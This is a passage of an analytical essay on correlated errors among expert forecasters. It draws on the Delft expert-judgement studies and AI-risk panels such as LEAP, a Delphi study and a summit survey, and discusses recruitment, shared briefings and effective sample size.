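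These results concern facts that someone in the group may half remember or can work out, and Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to such general-knowledge questions. When nobody has a decisive reason for an answer, discussion may achieve little more than exchanging numbers would. Findings conflict on whether social influence improves group estimates, and *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) links the conflict to how people's first answers are distributed. If four people say 4 and one says 34, the average is 10. If the fifth person then moves toward 4, the average becomes more accurate if the truth is 4 but less accurate if it is 10.

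Discussion among actual experts may change their correlation less than either experiment suggests. Wilson and Farrow cite a study by Hanea and colleagues in which experts answered privately, discussed their answers and then answered again, and the correlation between them was about the same before and after. Wilson and Farrow also see a drawback in hiding who gave which answer, as many procedures do to stop prominent people from dominating. Someone who sees five anonymous answers in agreement can't know to give them less weight if all five come from the same laboratory.

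### Measuring dependence with test questions

For decades, researchers at Delft have asked expert panels about the unknown quantities of interest and about other quantities from the same field whose true values the researchers know or will soon learn. They use these test questions to check each expert's accuracy, but the answers also show whether experts err in the same direction.

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined 28 Delft panels. They scored an expert's middle estimate on each test question as 1 if it was above the true value and −1 if it was below, then correlated the scores of each pair of experts. In a nuclear-safety panel on how released material disperses, eight experts answered 23 test questions. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.23 to 0.76 and averaged 0.55. The effective-number formula gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.55), or about 1.7 independent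 experts. At that average correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 1.8 independent experts.

In the raw scores, all eight experts erred in the same direction on 10 of the 23 questions. If they had erred independently, each with the same personal tendency to go high or low, this would have happened on fewer than one question on average.

Kallen and Cooke tested independence formally by comparing the pattern of scores in each panel with simulated patterns from independent experts. They rejected independence in 12 of the 26 testable panels, and remarked that this was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But they rejected it in 10 of the 11 panels with at least 19 test questions, and in only two of the 15 with fewer. A short test can detect only very strong dependence, so these results suggest that dependence is common and that many panels answered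 too few questions for the test to detect it. The one panel that passed a longer test, made up of five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents, still had an average correlation of 0.32 on its original 16 questions, which would make the five managers worth about 2.2 independent ones.

Recording only whether each estimate was too high or too low also loses information, since a near miss counts as much as a huge one. If errors are normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.55 between the directions of experts' errors corresponds to about 0.76 between the errors themselves. The eight nuclear experts would then be equivalent to 1.3 independent experts instead of 1.7. Kallen and Cooke thought they might find more dependence with more sensitive measures.

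Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, analysed the sizes of experts' errors in all 45 studies then in the Delft database. Each study had 3 to 77 experts and 5 to 48 test questions. According to the summary in Wilson and Farrow, 93 percent of the studies contained at least one pair of experts whose errors correlated above 0.67, and 73 percent contained a pair above 0.95. Strong negative correlations were much rarer, with 16 percent of the studies containing a pair below −0.67.

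These percentages are for the most similar pair in each study and reveal little about the average pair, which the effective-number formula uses. Ten experts form 45 pairs. If they answered ten questions with independent, normal errors, at least one pair would have a correlation above 0.67 by chance about half the time. Chance would almost never produce a correlation of 0.95, but a single question that both experts miss by an enormous margin can. Using only the ranking of the errors avoids that distortion. By that measure, the most similar pair had a correlation of 0.98 in a study of space debris, 0.84 in a study of leaking flanges and 0.38 in a third study, so the most similar experts make almost identical errors in some panels and only moderately similar ones in others.

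Wilson provides better evidence that the dependence is real and widespread. In studies with correlated experts, statistical models that allowed for the correlations produced better forecasts. Correlations that arose by chance would not have improved the forecasts much.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, respond to this work with a newer set of 49 studies and 530 experts. They observe that very few experts show large error correlations between questions. This agrees with one of Wilson's own findings, and it concerns dependence within one expert's answers, meaning whether a person who is too high on one question tends to be too high on the next. Two experts can each be unpredictable from question to question and still err in the same direction as each other on every question. Wilson found correlations between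 experts to be more common than correlations within one expert's answers. Cooke and colleagues did not measure dependence between experts in the newer data, and hoped others would.

### Why published correlations can mislead

Many published correlations between experts are higher than 0.55. Broomell and Budescu list correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasts, 0.76 to 0.79 for medical judgments and 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models. They also describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many pages the magazine sold each year. Their estimates correlated at 0.60 on average. If their errors were correlated at the same level, the 13 would be equivalent to only 1.6 independent forecasters.

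But the 0.60 is a correlation between judgments, and judgments also agree when people are right. In the Delft studies, too, the experts' middle estimates rose and fell closely with the true values. To remove what two judges have in common with the truth, one can use a formula that follows from Broomell and Budescu's equations. If both judges have validity v (the correlation between estimates and true values), the correlation that remains is

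(r − v²) / (1 − v²).

The baseball experts had an average validity of 0.66, and the average correlation between two experts in the same group was about 0.75. After controlling for the actual outcomes, a correlation of about 0.56 remains. Their accuracy therefore explains only part of their agreement, as Broomell and Budescu also concluded. If the *Time* staff had the same validity, the same adjustment would reduce their correlation from 0.60 to 0.29, and the 13 of them would be equivalent to 2.9 independent forecasters instead of 1.6.

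This correction can be too large, however, because it assumes that estimates respond fully to the truth. Sensible forecasters with weak evidence stay close to the usual figure, so all of them would be too low in an exceptionally good year for the magazine and too high in an exceptionally bad one. Their errors would correlate because they all lacked the same information. If each of the 13 had given the best estimate that their evidence allowed, with a validity of 0.66 and a correlation of 0.60 between estimates, their errors would correlate at about 0.69. A correlation of 0.60 between judgments can therefore overstate the correlation between errors or slightly understate it, and finding out which requires measuring the errors themselves.

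The correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models may already be correlations between errors. They come from *Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986), which combined forecasts of US national output from four large econometric models, using methods that included a joint distribution for the models' errors. If the figures are error correlations, the four models together were worth between 1.0 and 1.2 independent ones. The models are also a poor guide to how much people differ, because they were computer models of one economy.

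An experiment can also raise the correlation by giving everyone the same evidence. The *Time* staff all received the same five pieces of information, and the baseball experts saw only the statistics on the page. Outside a laboratory, experts choose much of their own evidence, and some know things others don't.

### Errors that everyone makes every time

While correlations between judgments can make dependence look too strong, correlations between errors can make it look too weak, because they leave out any bias that all the experts have on every question. A researcher can keep the bias in view by multiplying the raw errors, without first subtracting the averages, and dividing by the mean squared error. For a common bias b this gives

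(b² + ρσ²) / (b² + σ²),

which is 0.36 instead of 0.2 for the earlier panel with σ = 20 and a bias of 10 points. How much difference this makes in practice depends on the panel. The eight nuclear experts were below the true value in 120 of their 184 answers, or 65 percent, a clear lean to one side. Yet if one recalculates their average correlation from the raw scores, it rises only from 0.55 to 0.56, because most of their shared error changed direction from question to question.

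The loss is greatest with the most biased experts. Kallen and Cooke point out that some experts have every middle estimate on the same side of the truth. Such an expert's scores are all 1 or all −1, so they do not vary and cannot be correlated with anyone else's. If every expert on a panel always estimated too low, this method could not calculate a correlation for any pair, even though their errors would always be in the same direction.

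A correlation of middle estimates also leaves out errors in confidence. Delft experts usually give a low and a high figure that should enclose the true value 90 percent of the time. Across the 45 studies that Wilson and Farrow summarize, the true value fell inside these ranges only 52 percent of the time. Experts in fields as different as volcanoes and finance thus tend to make the same error, giving ranges that are too narrow. Averaging the ends of their ranges can make this worse. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. The average range is 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's own and contains no value that either of them thought likely.

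## What do the members of AI risk panels have in common?

The Delft researchers could measure shared error because they asked questions with known answers. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, so the evidence about AI panels comes mostly from records of whom the organizers invited, who accepted, and what everyone saw before answering. These records show what panelists had in common, but researchers usually have to infer how much it affected their forecasts.

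### Who gets invited and who accepts

LEAP's organizers wanted people a policymaker would be likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues drew up lists in four professions. The computer scientists were mainly highly cited AI researchers and researchers with top-rated conference papers, and the economists were mostly highly cited authors on technology and growth. The industry list covered technical staff at companies that build leading models or have raised at least $500 million. The policy list covered researchers at think tanks that work on AI.

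The full lists held about 4,000 people, of whom 280, or 7 percent, completed at least one survey. Participation ranged from 3 percent of the industry list to 11 percent of the policy list. By current job, the 339 panelists included 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees and 68 economists. Of the policy experts, 75 worked for just 17 organizations, including RAND, Brookings and Epoch AI. Colleagues at a think tank go to the same seminars and comment on one another's drafts, so they probably share some errors, but a list of employers can't show how many.

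The organizers also invited 172 people whom earlier invitees had recommended. Referrals can fill a panel with like-minded friends, so LEAP asked people to name two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This should bring in both sides of an argument. It is less likely to bring in someone who has never followed the argument, because people mostly know of opponents who take part in the same debates.

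The Delphi study recruited its panel less selectively. Saeri and colleagues invited people from their own database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, along with people nominated by participants. They also recruited through professional networks and a public form on which people could volunteer. They could track responses only for the database and the nominations, where 163 of 826 invitees completed the survey. The other 109 panelists, 40 percent of the total, must have come through the public form or the networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those appeals and didn't respond. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

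Many of the study's contributing authors sat on the panel. At least 14 contributing authors list an affiliation with MIT, where one of the research groups behind the study is based, and five more list the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Panelists also chose which of the 24 risks to rate, based on their expertise. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People often specialize in a danger because they think it is serious, so letting panelists choose could have raised the estimates. Specialists don't always seem to be the most alarmed, though. When all 272 panelists picked their three greatest concerns, overreliance on AI came eighth, but it came only twentieth in the severity ratings, which were given by specialists. This is weak evidence, because the two questions differ.

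### Ties to Effective Altruism

Effective Altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where money and careers can do the most good. Many of them, though far from all, consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers of this century. Murphy and colleagues found that 28 percent of LEAP's respondents had ties to the movement, compared with 14 percent of those invited. If all respondents had come from the original invitation lists, people with these ties would have been about 2.4 times as likely as others to take part.

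The definition of a tie to effective altruism was deliberately broad. It covered people who identified with the movement or publicly endorsed it, people who had received funding connected with it or whose employer had, and anyone whose work focused on AI safety or global catastrophic risks. A researcher could therefore count as affiliated because of their research topic alone, so the 28 percent partly measures what people work on.

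To see whether the imbalance mattered, the LEAP researchers used raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It gives more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups and less to the rest, repeating the adjustment until the weighted panel roughly matches the invitation list on several characteristics. This reduced the affiliated share from 28 to 12 percent. In each of the first three waves, the median change in the panel's forecasts was zero. Most changes were below 0.1 standard deviations of the experts' forecasts, and the largest was 0.38.

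This is evidence against affiliation being a strong source of dependence on those questions, but the test is less sensitive than it looks. Suppose affiliated panelists' forecasts averaged half a standard deviation higher than everyone else's, a considerable difference. Cutting their share by 16 percentage points would then lower the panel's average by only 0.08 standard deviations. Raking also changed the weights for age, profession and employment at a leading AI company, and some of these effects may have canceled out.

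Raking also cannot reveal an error that affiliated and unaffiliated panelists share. It assumes that the unaffiliated people who joined think like the unaffiliated people who declined. The three waves covered topics such as electricity use, drug discovery and self-driving cars, while only the ninth wave covered catastrophe. A worldview that hardly affects forecasts of electricity use could still affect forecasts of mass death.

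The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers weak evidence that affiliation affects risk estimates. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. But the experts also knew more about AI, and the superforecasters had been chosen for their accuracy on mostly short-term geopolitical questions, so affiliation could explain much of this eightfold gap or very little of it.

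Profession made little difference to experts' answers in LEAP. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on each question about the pace of AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Having four professions on a panel therefore doesn't guarantee four different viewpoints. However, the comparisons may have missed small differences. With 76 computer scientists and 68 economists, a true gap of a third of a standard deviation would fail to reach significance about half the time.

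### A panel chosen for concern about AI

The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders is a much clearer case of selection. The organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, asked attendees before the event for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The middle half of answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and none was below 5 percent.

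People who think AI poses little danger seldom lead efforts to prevent it from causing harm, and are unlikely to be invited to a meeting about existential risk. The organizers of one such meeting warned that their sample probably leaned toward people who were already convinced that the risks deserve attention. When a critic objected that most of the invitees came from one cluster of opinion, an organizer agreed that this was a fair description, given that the event was about existential risk.

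The people invited may well be right, since someone who has studied a danger for years may both worry more about it and understand it better. But if they are too pessimistic, inviting another 59 people in the same way would probably reproduce the error. The survey is good evidence of what this community's leaders believe, but it does little to show that people outside the community would reach the same figure.

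### Shared reading and briefing material

LEAP panelists explain their forecasts in writing, so readers can see directly some of what they read. In 2025 they forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Experts with high forecasts most often gave as their reason a single statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one. Experts with low forecasts mostly didn't mention it.

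It is documented that many experts used the same piece of evidence. It is less certain whether that evidence raised their forecasts, since people who are already optimistic may look for a quotation to support their view. Shared evidence can also be sound.

Organizers also add to the panelists' common reading. LEAP gives everyone background information and, where possible, a recent figure to start from. This prevents careless mistakes, but an error in the figure reaches the whole panel. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, it gave panelists a starting figure of 2 percent from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent.

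The median expert forecast 18 percent for 2030. If experts reached that number by assuming a ninefold rise, the newer figure would have led them to forecast about 37 percent. If they assumed a rise of 16 percentage points, it would have led them to about 20 percent. The outdated figure could have lowered the forecast by anything from 2 to 19 points, or by nothing if experts ignored it. Comparing experts with superforecasters wouldn't reveal the effect if both groups had started from the same figure.

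The Delphi study goes further, because exchanging views is part of the method. In the later rounds, panelists saw histograms of one another's ratings, the written comments, and summaries of those comments. At least some of the summaries were AI-generated. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, for example, the summary began with experts who predicted substantial to severe harm and ended with those who thought the danger implausible. Panelists with little time might read only the summary, and its emphasis would then influence many of them together. The Buenos Aires experiment showed that hearing other people's reasons can also reduce shared error, so the later ratings may be both better and less independent.

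The summit's organizers circulated memos by attendees, and some of the most popular ones emphasized the danger that a small group might use AI to seize power. In the survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more resources into addressing that danger. The critic who objected to the guest list suspected that the memos had influenced the answers. The organizer thought that many people had probably answered before reading them, but didn't have full data. Surveying half of the attendees before the memos went out and half after would have shown whether the memos had an effect.

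### Did earlier estimates settle on 5 percent by imitation?

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament received a list of seven earlier estimates of the danger from AI: 5 percent, 1 in 10, 5 percent, 5 percent, 0 to 10 percent, 0.05 percent and 5 percent. Critics have suggested that four of the seven are identical because the estimates came largely from one community, whose members influenced one another, and that the list then anchored the tournament's own experts.

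The evidence for the first of these two claims is thin. People like round numbers. If seven forecasters independently chose among 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent, each equally often, at least four would pick the same number about one time in six. Some of the entries also came from surveys of experts. A survey's median usually falls on a number that many respondents chose, so it is likely to be round even if nobody copied anyone.

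Imitation remains plausible because researchers in a small field read one another's work and face awkward questions if their estimates are far from the published ones. But four matching numbers don't demonstrate imitation, because they don't show that the forecasters knew of an earlier figure and would otherwise have given a different one.

There is somewhat more evidence that the list affected the tournament. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22 percent, suspected that others treated the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 as the most pessimistic respectable view and were reluctant to exceed it. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied the structure of a forecast by the researcher Joe Carlsmith and put in their own numbers. Carlsmith had divided the danger into steps and multiplied their probabilities. People who copy these steps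 also copy any mistake in them, such as a missing route to disaster, even if they disagree about every number.

But the superforecasters had the same list, and their median for extinction was 0.38 percent. If the list pulled everyone toward 5 percent, it pulled some people much less than others. The experts' median of 3 percent was also below 5 percent, though it might have been even lower without the list.

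The best evidence that presentation matters comes from members of the public who answered questions connected with the tournament. Their median estimate of the risk was 5 percent under one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million under another. The versions gave different examples, and one asked for percentages while the other asked for odds. Experts are probably less suggestible, but they also have no experience of extinction to check their estimates against. Giving the list to a random half of a panel would measure its effect directly.

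### Comparing the panels' answers

The three panels appear to disagree enormously about the danger, but they answered different questions.

| | LEAP, ninth wave | Delphi study | Summit survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | For each of 24 AI risks: over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or more in losses, or a comparable harm | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause |
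| Deadline | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Late 2030 | 2100 |
| Assumption | Slow or rapid AI progress | No additional measures against AI risk | None |
| Average | Median | Mean | Median and mean |
| Answer | By 2030: 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks | Median 25%, mean 34% |

LEAP's two figures for 2030 each assume a different pace of AI progress. In the first wave, experts on average gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress 28 percent, with moderate progress making up the rest. Weighting the figures in the table by these chances gives an overall chance of catastrophe of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 percent, depending on how dangerous moderate progress is. This is a rough guide, because it mixes means with medians and answers from different waves. Even so, the Delphi panel's estimates for most single risks are at least 14 times as high.

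Much of the gap comes from how the studies define "catastrophe". LEAP's threshold is over 800 million deaths, and the Delphi study's is one million. Saeri and colleagues cite this as one reason their results are hard to compare with those of forecasting tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent.

An outcome could also meet the Delphi panel's threshold without any deaths. The description of the top level on the panel's financial scale begins with "economic collapse", but the level starts at $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output. Ordinary crime can cost that much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert expects losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progress is slow. Interpolating between those years gives a total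 of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030.

These losses include crimes that would happen without AI. Whether AI-assisted fraud counts as catastrophic therefore depends on whether a panelist adds up losses over five years and whether they subtract what criminals would have stolen anyway. One Delphi panelist asked whether harm meant the total damage or the difference from a world without AI. Panelists who answered this differently would give different ratings even if they expected the same future.

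The public announcements included the definition of "catastrophic" but made it easy to miss. The University of Queensland (2026) reported "at least a 10 per cent chance" of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A reader who overlooks the "or" and remembers only the million deaths will misunderstand the result. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* opens with the finding about 18 of 24 risks and defines the term further down.

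The choice of average also widens the gap. As in the 2023 survey, a minority of very high answers can pull a mean far above the median, so a mean above 10 percent doesn't imply that most of the Delphi panel thought a catastrophe that likely. The answer format may have had a similar effect. Delphi panelists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, and people who fill in five boxes may leave a few points in each. A forecaster who types a probability can more easily enter a number as small as 0.08.

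LEAP also asked a question closer to the Delphi study's. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16 percent by 2031, which is within the 12.8 to 21.5 percent range of the Delphi panel's answers for its five most severe risks. Changing the threshold thus removes most of the apparent disagreement.

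The two panels probably still disagree somewhat. LEAP's 16 percent covers harm from AI of every kind, and its threshold of 50 deaths is far lower than the Delphi panel's million. Yet the Delphi panel gave 21.5 percent to dangerous capabilities alone, so its estimates imply at least that chance of one or more catastrophes. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask for a joint probability and the risks probably overlap. However, the panels could differ for reasons other than their members' outlook, because the Delphi scale included political and social harms that LEAP's question left out.

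The summit survey is harder to match with either. It would count a world in which AI systems take control without killing anyone, because that is disempowerment. LEAP would not call that a catastrophe, but it would count the death of a fifth of humanity followed by recovery, which the summit survey would not. One summit respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The median LEAP forecast for 2100 was 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, compared with the summit's 25 percent. The summit's guest list probably explains part of this difference, but nobody can say how much until both groups answer the same question.

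### Why the margin of error misses these gaps

Any panel's margin of error, like the Delphi study's intervals, accounts only for chance variation in who took part. In the summit survey, the standard deviation of the answers was 24.2 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is 24.2/√59, or 3.2 points. This gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 28 to 40 percent. A different guest list, definition or set of memos could move the mean well outside that interval.

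Groups answering the same question can differ by far more than their sampling error. On the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, the median was 62 percent for LEAP's experts, 70 percent for its superforecasters and 35 percent for the public. LEAP's public sample began with about 1,400 people. If their answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the sampling error would be only about 2 points either way, while the public and expert medians differ by 27 points. The large sample makes the estimate of public opinion more precise, but it can't show whether the public or the experts are closer to the truth.

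Recruitment, wording and briefing can give a whole panel a shared error, which extra members don't reduce. Suppose that this error is typically 10 points, an invented figure, and that answers vary as much as in the summit survey. A panel of 59 then typically misses by 10.5 points and a panel of 1,000 by 10.0, although the standard error falls from 3.2 to 0.8. The extra people would help more if the shared error were smaller. But researchers can't estimate its size from a single panel's answers, because all the members were recruited the same way and read the same question.

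Comparing panels gives some idea of how much error the members of each panel share, provided that the panels ask the same question and have little in common. But existing panels overlap. LEAP's policy experts and the Delphi study's contributing authors both include staff of RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both LEAP and the 2022 tournament, and both included superforecasters. If these panels agreed, some of their agreement would come from the people, employers and methods they share.

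## Does wide disagreement mean that AI experts judge independently?

Experts on AI risk panels share employers, reading and briefing material, yet their forecasts differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the prominent researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. In LEAP, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to account for at least half of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected a tenth or less.

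Wide disagreement among AI experts shows that they are not all repeating the same figure, because their estimates would then have no spread. It does not show that they judge independently, since experts who have never copied a number from anyone can still share a large error.

### Why the spread leaves out the shared error

Each expert's estimate is the sum of three terms:

estimate of expert i = t + s + uᵢ,

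where t is the true value, s the shared error and uᵢ the individual error. Subtracting one expert's estimate from another's leaves uᵢ − uⱼ, because t and s are the same for both and cancel. The standard deviation, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) and every other measure of spread depend only on such differences. They therefore measure individual error alone.

Suppose 300 experts answer a question, and each answer contains an individual error and an error shared by all the experts, both typically 10 points. The answers have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the usual standard error of the mean is 10/√300, or about 0.6 points. But the average typically misses the true value by √(10² + 10²/300), or about 10 points. Half of each expert's error variance is shared, so the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5 and the effective number of experts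 is about 2.

The spread would look the same if the shared error were larger, smaller or absent:

| Typical shared error | Spread of the 300 answers | Usual standard error | Typical miss of the average | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 300 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.6 | 30.0 | 1.1 |

More disagreement lowers the correlation if the shared error stays the same. With individual errors of 30 points and a shared error of 10, the correlation is 0.1 and the effective number rises from 2.0 to 9.7. But the panel's average is slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 10.1 points. The effective number rises only because a single member's typical error is now 32 points instead of 14.

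Economic forecasts show that the spread of a panel's answers can reveal little about their accuracy. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compares human forecasters with a panel of AI personas, which are copies of a language model, each told to answer as a different kind of person. The personas hardly disagreed. The middle half of their answers usually fell within a range of 0.001 percentage points, while the typical range for the human panel was 0.17 points or more. Yet the two panels had identical errors in seven of sixteen comparisons on the main sample, and nearly identical errors in many others. The humans were more accurate on unemployment in the current year (an error of 0.10 points against 0.20), and the personas on economic growth two years ahead (0.60 against 0.90).

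Disagreement can still indicate which questions are hard. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) examines a group of AI advisers that forecast asset prices. Its author founded the company that develops the platform it studies. The advisers' errors were larger when their forecasts were further apart. But a forecast of no change also had larger errors on nearly the same occasions, because the advisers disagreed most about volatile assets. A simple rule based on past volatility identified the more accurate forecasts better than the advisers' disagreement did. On average, the advisers were about as accurate as the forecast of no change, so their agreement was not a sign of skill.

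### What LEAP's split of the variation measures

LEAP's researchers measured two kinds of variation. For many quantities, each forecaster gave a middle value and a lower and upper quartile, meaning values that the forecaster thought the outcome had a one-in-four chance of falling below or above. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three numbers and mixed all the curves into one. They then divided the variance of the mixture with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

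total variance = average variance of each forecaster's own curve + variance of the curves' means.

In an invented example, two experts each draw a curve for the share of work hours that AI will assist. One curve has a mean of 10 percent and the other has a mean of 30 percent, and both have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each expert's own uncertainty therefore has a variance of 100. The disagreement between them also has a variance of 100, because each mean is 10 points from the midpoint of 20, so uncertainty and disagreement each make up half of the total variance.

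LEAP's experts came close to this. Across all the questions that let them express uncertainty, disagreement between forecasters made up 51 percent of the variation, and each forecaster's own uncertainty made up the other 49 percent. Disagreement accounted for 47 percent on work hours in 2030 and 59 percent on sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2027. Among the public, it accounted for 63 percent overall.

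Neither part contains the shared error. If every expert's curve were 10 points too high, both variances would be the same as if the curves were centered correctly.

The experts' own uncertainty could still provide a clue, if they state it accurately. An expert who allows for every possible mistake, including mistakes that the whole field may be making, gives a curve about as wide as their actual errors. In a large panel, the variance of the disagreement is (1 − ρ) times the variance of a typical expert's errors. (This ρ counts a constant bias as part of the correlation.) If the experts' curves have the right width, then

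ρ = 1 − disagreement / own uncertainty = 1 − 51/49,

which is roughly zero. Taken at face value, LEAP's split would mean that the experts' errors are independent.

But experts are usually too confident. If their actual errors are typically twice as large as their curves imply, the error variance is four times the stated variance, and ρ is 1 − 51/(4 × 49), or 0.74. The Delft experts were even more overconfident. Their 90 percent ranges contained the truth 52 percent of the time, so their errors, if normally distributed, were typically 2.3 times as large as the ranges implied. If the LEAP experts were equally overconfident, ρ would be 0.81, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 1.2 independent experts.

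This calculation is too rough to serve as an estimate. LEAP asked for quartiles, which experts may judge better than 90 percent ranges, and the researchers had to extrapolate each curve beyond those quartiles. The 51 percent is also an average over very different questions. But the calculation shows that the same split is compatible with either almost complete independence or almost complete dependence, depending on how overconfident the experts are.

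### Why the professions agree

Half of LEAP's variation comes from disagreement, but hardly any of that disagreement is between the panel's four professions. Murphy and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit the popular picture of skeptical economists and optimistic AI company employees.

Experts may agree because the evidence is good. Economists have seen earlier technologies spread more slowly than their inventors promised, and engineers know what the newest systems can do. If people with such different knowledge make similar forecasts, each profession has in effect checked the others' work, and their agreement is a reason for confidence.

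The other explanation is that all four professions use the same evidence. They see the same test results and company announcements, and LEAP gives them the same background material. If an economist and an engineer both base their forecasts on the same widely shared chart of AI progress, neither forecast is an independent check on the other.

The written explanations show that experts can share evidence and still disagree. One expert wrote that progress since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 did not justify expecting rapid AI progress over the next five years. Another found the progress over the same period immense and thought it could lead to highly autonomous systems. Suppose that one forecaster expects all of a recently published growth rate to continue and another expects half of it. If the published rate is 20 points too high, that error adds 20 points to the first forecast and 10 to the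 second, even though the forecasters disagree about how to use the figure.

Both explanations can be true, since the evidence everyone uses may be excellent. Researchers could tell them apart before the outcomes are known by checking what each profession relied on. If economists reached 18 percent of work hours from surveys of firms and engineers reached it from tests of AI systems, their agreement would be stronger evidence for that figure than if both had started from LEAP's figure of 2 percent.

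Disagreement can also be concentrated in one step of a forecast. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they differed on what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they differed on how fast AI would progress. Experts can still share a mistake about a step that contributes little to the disagreement, and that mistake would add error to every forecast without making the forecasts differ more.

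### Beliefs that come in bundles

If profession doesn't explain who disagrees with whom, general outlook may. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published work or professional experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Field found two clusters of belief:

- **AI as a controllable tool.** People who thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly.
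- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** People who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The clusters are groups of statements, not people. Field connected two statements if their ratings correlated at 0.25 or more and the correlation was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.25 is weak, since one rating accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance in the other. Many respondents held beliefs from both clusters. Before reading anything, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both.

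Respondents' familiarity with AI safety research was correlated with which cluster they belonged to. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that outperform people), 15 percent thought that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In either case, people who have read the same literature may share its mistakes, and people who haven't read it may all be missing the same argument.

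Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts, three about the dangers of powerful technology and one ordinary news article for comparison. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not enough to show that the texts had an effect. Field takes this as a sign of stable worldviews. But a short excerpt is a weak test of stability, and only 87 people reached the final part.

The sample limits what the clusters can show about experts in general. About 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded. Only about a tenth of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single Cambridge fellowship program, which also funded the study. The safety researchers' average rating for "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. Some of that gap may come from what the program's members read and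 discussed together, or from whom it admitted.

### Four months of argument in the persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people with opposing views a long time to change one another's minds. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first answered alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Superforecasters and experts later debated one another. The organizers paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

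The organizers couldn't reward long-range forecasts for accuracy within a reasonable time, so they used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who predicted best received the highest scores.

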